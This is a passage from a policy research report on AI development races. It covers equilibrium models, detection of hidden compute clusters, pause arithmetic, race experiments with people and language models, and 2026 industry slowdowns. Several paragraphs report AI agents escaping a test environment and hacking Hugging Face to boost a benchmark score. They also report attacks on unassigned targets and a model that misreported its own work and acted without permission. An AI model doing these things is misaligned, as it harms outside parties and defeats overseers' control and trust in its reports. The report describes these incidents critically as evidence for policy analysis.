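They then suppose that each developer fears the other might never stop, whatever happens. Say each believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The two could still stop at the same moment if news of a stop takes more than 2.3 years on average to reach the other developer. If the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each developer prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will follow quickly.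 Partial improvements in monitoring may therefore be worse than none if trust is very low.

What the monitoring reveals also matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest model, two developers run a higher risk when they know each other's capability than when neither knows even its own, because both are tempted to take chances when the race is close. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) takes up the same question. Fudenberg and Koh describe its model as showing how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. A joint project therefore has a reason to seek inspections that confirm whether a rival is keeping to a limit without revealing exactly how close the race is.

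### When waiting gives no protection

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a much bleaker result about the last step of a race, when two developers could each deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the second developer receives a share S. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each developer D. The two payoffs are:

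First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. The developer prefers to go first whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), however bad the disaster would be. Suppose I is 1, D is 20, the AGI is 80% likely to be safe and the loser gets nothing. A developer will then deploy if the AGI is worth more than 1.25, even though deployment has a positive expected value only above 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the top of the range to 11.25 but does not change the bottom.

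This result depends on what happens if a developer waits. Tan assumes that its rival then deploys immediately, at the same risk, so waiting can't prevent a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a rival may respond to restraint with restraint, which is why danger can slow the race. Tan also contrasts his model with that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. In Tan's view, their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyzed a series of US–China games. Mutual sabotage is the equilibrium of the simplest game, but accumulating risks to both countries could create conditions for cooperation.

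Even on Tan's assumptions, a verified lead reduces race pressure for a while. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can weigh the pros and cons as a monopolist would. The pressure returns as the rival gets closer, and a developer that learns it is about to lose may also rush out an unsafe system first.

Tan also finds that if a developer thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, fear of disaster becomes a reason to deploy sooner. In the example, a project that rated its own AGI 80% safe and its rival's 70% safe would gain 2 from pre-empting the rival, which is more than the whole cost of deployment. It would therefore rather deploy at any value of V than let the rival go first. A project founded to make AI safe would be especially open to this reasoning. Sharing the prize can delay deployment, but the loser's share has to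 be large. In the example, the loser would need 44% of the prize for deployment to wait until it benefits the two developers taken together, and that share approaches half as the cost of disaster rises. MacAskill would offer outsiders some equity, but by Tan's formula a small stake would do little to ease the pressure in a close race.

### How much an outsider could hide

How well an exclusive project could avoid these problems depends largely on how many chips could end up outside its control. Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

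By public estimates, about 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist, and analysts have traced 15.7 million of them to their corporate owners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think much of the rest could also be traced, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, because these need unusual cooling equipment, while smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings.

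This applies to sites that nobody has tried to disguise. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They caution that the 10,000-chip limit comes from a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce comparable power, so a state might generate it in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that underwater data centres and training spread over many small sites would be hard to detect with satellites and inspections.

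A company would have a harder time hiding from its own government. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated that a secret training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, 50 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts to finish within two years. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity to disguise that load.

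Splitting the work makes each site easier to hide but adds sites to find. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on clusters of 16 chips would need about 130 sites. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them within two years, if inspectors never overlooked a cluster in a building they visited. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 sites, and the same chance of finding one would take about 24,000 inspections a year, or 40,000 if the clusters were hidden in much larger businesses. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall leaves out power generated off the grid and assumes that inspectors can trust the meters, so these figures are weak evidence about how easily inspectors would find a secret programme run by a state.

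For that case, the best available estimate comes from *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group estimated that if China started a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection, according to the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post. In that post, the group described its uncertainty as substantial.

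In the scenario, the covert programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has 200 million, about half of which are used for AI research and development, so the programme has about 0.5% as much research compute as everyone else. If progress were proportional to compute, the programme would make in a year less than two days' worth of the others' progress. If progress rose only with the square root of compute, it would make about 26 days' worth. Neither calculation includes stolen weights or leaked algorithms, which could matter far more than the chips. A deal made late in the takeoff period would also be riskier, because a hidden programme would start from much stronger AI.

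### What is left of a twelve-month lead

Suppose a joint project is 12 months ahead, meaning that its rival would need 12 months at its usual speed to match the project's best model. The project can pause until the rival draws level, but it has to subtract the progress it can't see and the time the rival saves by theft. The pause also becomes shorter if the rival speeds up:

Possible pause = (visible lead − hidden progress − time saved by theft) / rival's speed

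The table uses invented figures, in months, to show how much each part matters. A speed of 1 is the rival's usual speed.

| Situation | Visible lead | Hidden progress | Saved by theft | Rival's speed | Possible pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company before a merger | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Joint project, rival does not react | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Joint project, rival speeds up, hides more and steals more | 12 | 3 | 4 | 1.25 | 4 |
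| Exclusive project, only a slow covert programme remains | 12 | 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 50 |

In the third row, the merger doubles the lead but adds no usable time, the outcome Hadshar and Davidson feared. The fourth row shows why a ban on outside development could be worth more than a longer lead. Slowing the rival to a tenth of its usual speed turns the same five usable months into more than four years.

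However, a long pause gives thieves more time to steal the project's best weights. If the chance of theft were 3% a month, it would be 11% over four months but 78% over fifty. A theft would wipe out the entire lead at once. A project that could not tell whether its weights had been stolen would not know whether it was safe to keep waiting, and if Tan is right about the endgame, it would feel pressure to resume well before its rival caught up.

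The same formula gives the lead needed for a pause of any length. If hidden progress and theft reduce the lead by seven months, as in the third row, a six-month pause needs a visible lead of 13 months against a rival at its usual speed, and 14.5 months against one that has sped up by a quarter. A two-year pause needs 31 and 37 months, respectively. Under the common limit in Gan's model, the takeoff period lasts 51 months longer than in a three-way race. A project would need a lead of almost five years to slow down that much on its own against a rival at its usual speed.

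A project with a lead of a little over a year therefore seems able to pause for a few months, provided that it can judge its rival's internal progress to within a few months and keep its weights secure. A pause of several years would require outsiders to be much slower, so China would have to either take part or accept a limit that others can check. Inspectors would need to find the larger sites, which current methods can mostly do unless a state works hard to conceal them. They could miss some chips, because a hidden programme with 1% of the project's compute would probably fall further behind every month, as long as it could not copy the project's work.

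A project needs a shorter lead to cut fewer corners than to pause for a long time. A project with a usable lead of four months could spend an extra month testing each of its next four models without falling behind, but it would then have no time left for a pause.

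## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated development races

Formal race models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Laboratory experiments can show whether real people do so in similar games. The players in these experiments can't merge, so the evidence on mergers is indirect. It comes from how players react when a rival cuts corners and how behaviour changes when there are fewer players.

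### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They put the participants in pairs and asked each person to run a company in a technology race with these rules:

1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.
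2. Two Safe players earn 1 point each for the round, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. From the fifth round on, the game has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
4. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Players who tie get half each.
5. The winner may then have a setback and lose everything. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, which varied between groups.

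If both players always choose Safe, each can expect 59 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 61 points when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and still chose it 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). A person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation. However, 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two, and the difference isn't significant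 in a regression that accounts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The lack of a clear response to the level of danger fits poorly with the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, in which developers slow down when the danger is great enough.

A player who was sure to win would have had little reason to choose Unsafe at the two higher risk levels. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60%, each Unsafe choice adds almost 7 percentage points to the winner's chance of losing about 110 points. That lowers the winner's score by about 7 points on average, while the choice earns at most 1.4. Competition with a rival is therefore the obvious explanation for so many Unsafe choices, but every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how many would have chosen Unsafe without one, perhaps because they misunderstood the odds or enjoyed the gamble.

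The better evidence for race pressure is how participants reacted to each other. Among people who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han call the rival's last move their most robust predictor. But in the regression they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds ratio falls to 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

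The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is even weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant in a slightly different regression. If the participant had just chosen Unsafe, being further ahead was estimated to raise the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

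The rules also give a losing player a reason to choose Unsafe other than catching up. Only the winner can have a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the higher payment for Unsafe at no risk. A careless AI company in second place might cause a disaster that harms everyone, as in Polborn's model, so it would have more reason to be careful than these players did.

### Language models and larger races

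*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the human participants in the same game, using 60 players per model. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for humans. Some models responded to the level of risk far more than people did. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

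They then extended the game to three, four and five companies, so this is the race experiment closest to the question of mergers. Only two small OpenAI models took part, making 6,120 decisions across 180 races. The table shows their shares of Unsafe choices.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

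Neither model became steadily more or less careful as companies were added. Each figure comes from only 30 races, ten at each risk level, so differences of a few points may be noise. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe only 50 to 58% of the time in separate two-company races, but those races weren't designed to match the larger ones, and Pham and colleagues don't treat the difference from the larger races as an effect of group size.

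The payments also changed with the number of companies. If everybody plays Safe, each company earns 0.33 points a round with three companies, earns nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. A model that chose Unsafe more often in a larger race might have been reacting to the lower earnings rather than to the extra rivals.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The wording of the prompt also affected the models' choices far more than the number of rivals did. Telling models to act as the most rather than the least risk-loving executive changed the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage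 points, whereas adding companies never changed it by more than 11. These results are weak evidence of how a merger would affect companies run by people.

### Contests with fewer contestants

Experimental economists have more evidence on the number of competitors, from games unrelated to AI. In a Tullock contest, each player spends money to try to win a prize, and nobody gets their spending back. A player's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. Spending is like race effort because it improves one player's chances only by reducing everyone else's.

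If N players are rational and care only about expected earnings, each should spend (N − 1)/N² of the prize. Two developers are more dangerous than four in Polborn's model because of this same expression.

*Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2014) tested this prediction with 156 people in groups of two, four or nine. Participants played ten rounds, each time with new opponents, and could spend up to 1,200 tokens competing for a prize of 1,000 tokens, worth $10.

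| Contestants | Predicted spending each | Actual spending each | Actual spending in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 250 | 331 | 662 |
| Four | 188 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Nine | 99 | 326 | 2,934 |

Individual spending did not differ significantly between group sizes, although according to the theory participants should have spent less in larger groups. Total spending in groups of nine was almost three times the value of the prize.

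If the danger comes from developers' combined effort, these figures suggest that merging four developers into two would cut that effort by about 45%. If it comes from the most reckless developer, as Polborn assumes, the highest individual spending matters rather than the average. Lim and colleagues found that spending was more spread out in larger groups, with more people spending almost nothing and more spending a great deal. The biggest spender in a group of four will therefore tend to spend more than the bigger spender in a group of two. Either way, the experiment does not support Polborn's prediction that a partial merger would make things worse, though its participants faced no risk of catastrophe.

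However, Lim and colleagues note that three earlier contest experiments generally found lower individual spending with more contestants, a result Polborn's argument depends on. In *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, List, van Soest and colleagues explain that, in theory, effort rises with the number of contestants if large strokes of good luck are common and falls if they are rare. If this applies to AI, the effect of a merger would depend on how often a developer leaps ahead through a lucky discovery.

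### Whether two rivals restrain themselves better than four

Fewer rivals might also find it easier to hold back together. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2021), in *Group Size and Matching Protocol in Contests*, had 180 students play 25 rounds of a Tullock contest in groups of two or three. Some kept the same opponents and others got new ones each round. In pairs, players who kept the same opponent spent 54 tokens on average, compared with 59 for those whose opponents changed. In groups of three, keeping the same opponents made no significant difference to spending.

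Baik and colleagues think that fixed pairs managed some tacit collusion, meaning that both players held back without agreeing to. A player with one opponent can answer a high bid with a high bid and a low bid with a low one. With two opponents, a response to one also affects the other, who didn't deserve it. The restraint was modest, since fixed pairs still spent 20% more than theory predicts for players who don't cooperate at all, compared with 49% more for fixed groups of three.

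Experiments on markets show the same pattern more strongly. In these games, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Firms earn most if they all produce less, but each is tempted to produce more. Competition authorities want to prevent this kind of restraint, but developers would need something similar to slow a race. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) found some collusion with two firms, output about as theory predicts with three, and no collusion with four or five.

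Later work mostly supports this. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier experiments with two new ones, which had 368 participants, and found that collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four. More time doesn't seem to help larger groups collude. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let firms play for 1,200 periods, pairs gradually became collusive, but none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

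These results favour a partial merger, since they suggest that two remaining developers could restrain themselves where four could not. There are two reasons to give them less weight. First, firms in a market earn a profit every period and can punish a cheat in the next one, but developers racing for one decisive prize may have no next period. Restraint was weaker in Baik and colleagues' experiment, which is somewhat closer to a race because every round has a winner. Second, the number of firms may matter less than it seems. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021) reports no direct effect of the number of firms once the incentive to collude is held constant. Two firms may hold back more than four because each gains more by it, so an agreement that changed four developers' incentives could work as well as a merger.

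Talking also helps competitors restrain themselves. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) found that firms in a market game earned higher profits when they could communicate, regardless of how many firms were in the market. Separate developers might therefore get some of the restraint of a merger through regular contact, although the firms in the game, unlike AI developers, had no secret research to hide from each other.

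### An experiment that would test a merger

A direct test would need to change the number of decision-makers and keep everything else the same. Researchers could randomly assign groups of four people to one of these arrangements:

- four rival companies
- two companies with two members each
- one company with four members
- four rival companies under a binding speed limit

Members of a merged company would vote on each choice and share its winnings equally. The total prize would be the same in every arrangement, and a merged company would move no faster than an unmerged one. These controls would separate the effect of having fewer rivals from the effect of pooling resources. Random assignment matters because people who chose to merge might already be more cautious.

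Every Unsafe choice by any company should also add to the chance of an accident that wipes out the earnings of all four players and of a fifth person who makes no decisions. Comparing accident rates under the single company and under the speed limit would show whether a merger achieves anything that a common limit doesn't. The two-company arrangement would test Polborn's warning about partial mergers. A further version could give the single company an outside rival, or pay a bonus to whichever member contributed most, to see whether racing starts again inside it.

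Such an experiment would be larger than earlier ones but not expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation between two arrangements, researchers would need about 140 groups in each, or 2,800 people in all. Fernández Domingos and Han offered at most £7 a person, and at that rate paying participants would cost less than £20,000.

Higher pay would not make the stakes realistic. Somebody who risks £2 on a 90% chance of a setback may treat it as a game, while the head of an AI company who expects both a fortune and a possible catastrophe may be more careful or less. Role-playing with experienced officials and executives could make the decisions more lifelike, but it is hard to control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from a strategy game called Intelligence Rising,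 based on interviews with its three senior facilitators. That method can reveal considerations that a simple game omits, but it can't isolate the effect of having fewer rivals.

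## What developers' conduct shows about the pressures a merger would remove

Several AI companies had to choose between speed and safety in 2026, and their executives explained many of these choices in public. The choices and explanations help identify the pressures that make companies hurry, only some of which a merger would relieve.

### Six pressures and three possible mergers

The prize for arriving first is the pressure that race models study most, but developers and officials describe at least five others.

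One pressure is the fear that a worse actor will win, which could make even a selfless developer hurry. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Another is money that companies already owe or have promised. About 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and Quartz noted that Amodei calls the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

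Governments add pressure to race for national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" in September, arguing that China wouldn't (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Some people are also impatient for AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Prestige is another pressure. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, described "many bitter rivalries" in the industry (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

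The table shows what each kind of merger would probably do to these pressures if it worked as planned.

| Pressure | Leading US companies merge | US and its allies merge | US and China merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for arriving first | Weakens it: members stop racing each other but still race China | Weakens it a little more, because allies control much of the chip supply | Removes most of it, if members share the prize and nobody builds in secret |
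| Fear that a worse actor wins | Weakens it between companies; leaves the fear of authoritarian states | Also weakens allies' fear of American control | Weakens it, though each side may fear that the other will take over the project |
| Revenue and investor commitments | Weakens them: fewer rivals can take customers, but investors still expect a return | Weakens them; removes them only if governments buy out investors | Weakens them; removes them only if governments buy out investors |
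| National security | Leaves it | Leaves it between the US and China | Weakens it |
| Impatience for benefits | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Prestige and rivalry between teams | Weakens it or moves it inside the project | Weakens it or moves it inside the project | May turn it into rivalry between national teams |

A merger of American companies would mainly end the competition between those companies. How much time this could free up depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A merged American project might therefore have a lead of 6 to 12 months, compared with the few months the leading company has now. This estimate does not account for theft or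 hidden progress.

Amodei's September essay argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so even he seems to want more time than such a merger would provide. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), called for many years of slowdown, which he thinks would probably need an agreement with China.

A government-led merger could also increase the national security pressure. The US government would have the most say under both Belfield's and MacAskill's designs, and an administration that agreed with Bessent would have little interest in using the project's lead to wait.

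### Companies that blame their competitors

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise it had made in 2023. The first version of its responsible scaling policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The version that took effect in February, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out plans that the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic won't commit to following them alone. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

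Anthropic based its argument on the world's safety, not its own profits. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. But Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". The February decision is therefore evidence of what the company expected competition to do, not an example of a rival forcing it to drop a safeguard.

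Competition was also only part of the explanation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research institute, had described the highest of its security standards as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

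Merging companies would not make the tests clearer. It might improve security if a government took part, but a government could also help separate companies. Anthropic kept some commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A common limit with reliable inspections could provide that confidence without a merger.

In July, 1,386 employees of rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they didn't propose a merger or ask anyone to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of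 them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause now but want to be able to have one later, with support from a third party.

These people know the companies from the inside, and a complaint that rivals share is harder to dismiss than one company's excuse. However, the signatories chose themselves, so the statement is not a survey of AI workers' views. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios.

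Companies also have reasons to blame competition even if it doesn't drive them. Blaming it excuses them for carrying on, makes the government responsible for the outcome, and may lead to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists similar criticisms of the statement, including that the industry could in theory stop the work itself. According to Curi and colleagues, New York state legislator Alex Bores observed that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to push for the opposite.

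In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned because he didn't want to contribute to what he saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement, so his decision is good evidence that he meant what he said. It is weaker evidence about why Anthropic's leaders hurry, because a sincere employee can still be wrong about his employer's motives.

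Amodei's own explanation fits the table better than it fits the simple story about competing companies. He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. A merger of American companies would not change any of these reasons, though a merger with China might deal with the first.

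### Slowing down while rivals remained

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, although their rivals had agreed to nothing in return. Competition therefore did not make it impossible for a company to slow down alone.

OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. Curi and colleagues describe this as a pause in parts of its frontier development.

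On September 28 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

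Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel the model, because customers don't want software that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. And OpenAI stayed in the race, since it planned to work on making future models safer and expected them to be even more capable. The cancellation shows that a company can forgo a release while rivals remain, but it is little evidence of whether a company would forgo developing more capable models.

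Anthropic's delay is a better test. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It was moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance the frontier to alignment projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

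In this case, Anthropic slowed some of its development without a faulty product pressuring it to, but it may have had motives besides safety. Amodei announced the delay in an essay proposing new laws, and said the company's measures showed that it believed in those proposals. If Congress adopted them, Anthropic's rivals would have to follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times outside forces leave it little choice.

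The US government also pushed developers to hold back models. Earlier in the year, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan. A company that expects the government to hold back risky models loses less by holding back its own. The threat of compulsory delays may therefore have contributed to the voluntary ones in autumn 2026.

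The delays contradict the claim that no company can slow down alone, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that a company gives up a lot by doing so. A company under heavy race pressure would still take precautions that required little sacrifice, so what the delays show about that pressure depends on how much Anthropic gave up.

### How much time the delays bought

Amodei called the six-week postponement of pretraining "very substantial" in a race between companies a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that it would delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimated delay is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues during the postponement. The estimate covers only the postponed pretraining, so the transfer of 100 employees might add to the delay.

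In Gan's model, losing six weeks of lead would reduce a developer's odds of beating a given rival by about 10%, while losing two or three days would reduce them by less than 1%. If the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic gave up little by delaying, so the delay is weak evidence that developers can resist race pressure.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it, but the company has adopted it only as an experiment. Lifland estimates that a wait applied throughout the takeoff period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's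 estimates. They say the effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every company, at least to begin with. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Amodei thinks a delay of a year or two would be valuable, but the measures he has voluntarily adopted provide a few weeks.

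Race pressure would produce roughly this pattern, which is better evidence of such pressure than anything the companies say about it. But the pattern doesn't show which pressure is responsible. A company that feared losing customers to OpenAI would behave this way, and so would one that feared China or one that was eager to cure diseases. A merger of American companies would change the first company's behaviour much more than the other two's.

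The companies' reactions to each other would help separate these explanations. If OpenAI accepted a limit that Anthropic could check, and Anthropic then slowed down much more than it has so far, competition between the two would be the likely cause of its current pace. If Anthropic carried on at the same speed, a merger of the two would probably achieve little either. Nobody has run this test, because the slowdowns of 2026 were temporary and hard for rivals to verify. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

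### Competition that makes AI safer

A merger would also remove some useful competition. Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", relies on it. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A single project would have less reason to care about such practices, because researchers who wanted to work on frontier AI would have no other employer to choose.

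Amodei is describing his own company's success, so his account deserves some skepticism. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but thinks it may give a false signal, since job candidates have a reason to praise Anthropic's practices whether or not they care about them.

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, and that some companies later introduced comparable filters to block help with bioweapons. The timing fits a race to the top, though the other companies may have had their own reasons. Imitation can also lower standards. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February, many observers thought it had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summed up their reaction by asking why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't.

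Amodei admits that the strategy has another drawback. A company has the most influence over its rivals' safety practices when it is in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a capabilities race as well as a safety race, and that the harm outweighs the benefit if the safety standards at the "top" are still far too low.

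There is little evidence that customers reward safety. Amodei says only that customers "sometimes" have an effect like that of job candidates. Customers have good reason to pay for a model that is honest and follows instructions, and Astra's faults were in these areas. They have less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, and they can't easily tell which company provides it. Competition for customers may therefore improve everyday reliability without changing the hazard externality.

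Investors, at least, didn't punish Anthropic for its delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have agreed with the AI Futures Project that the measures would delay Anthropic very little.

Rivals also have an interest in publicising each other's failures. Amodei's September essay detailed how OpenAI's agents had attacked targets they had not been asked to attack, and used the incident as one of two main arguments for slowing the industry down. He added that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. If the two companies had belonged to one project, its leaders would have had more reason to keep the incident quiet, and no competitor would have gained by publicising it. Hugging Face might still have exposed the breach, since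 according to Nolan it detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. But the public can't rely on victims to report failures that stay inside a laboratory.

Outside evaluators could replace some of this scrutiny. Anthropic has begun to give evaluators roughly the same access its employees have, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, encourages other companies to take similar steps. A joint project would need such evaluators even more than separate companies do. It would also have to let them publish what they find, because there would be no rival to publish it instead.

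## Measurements of what alignment costs

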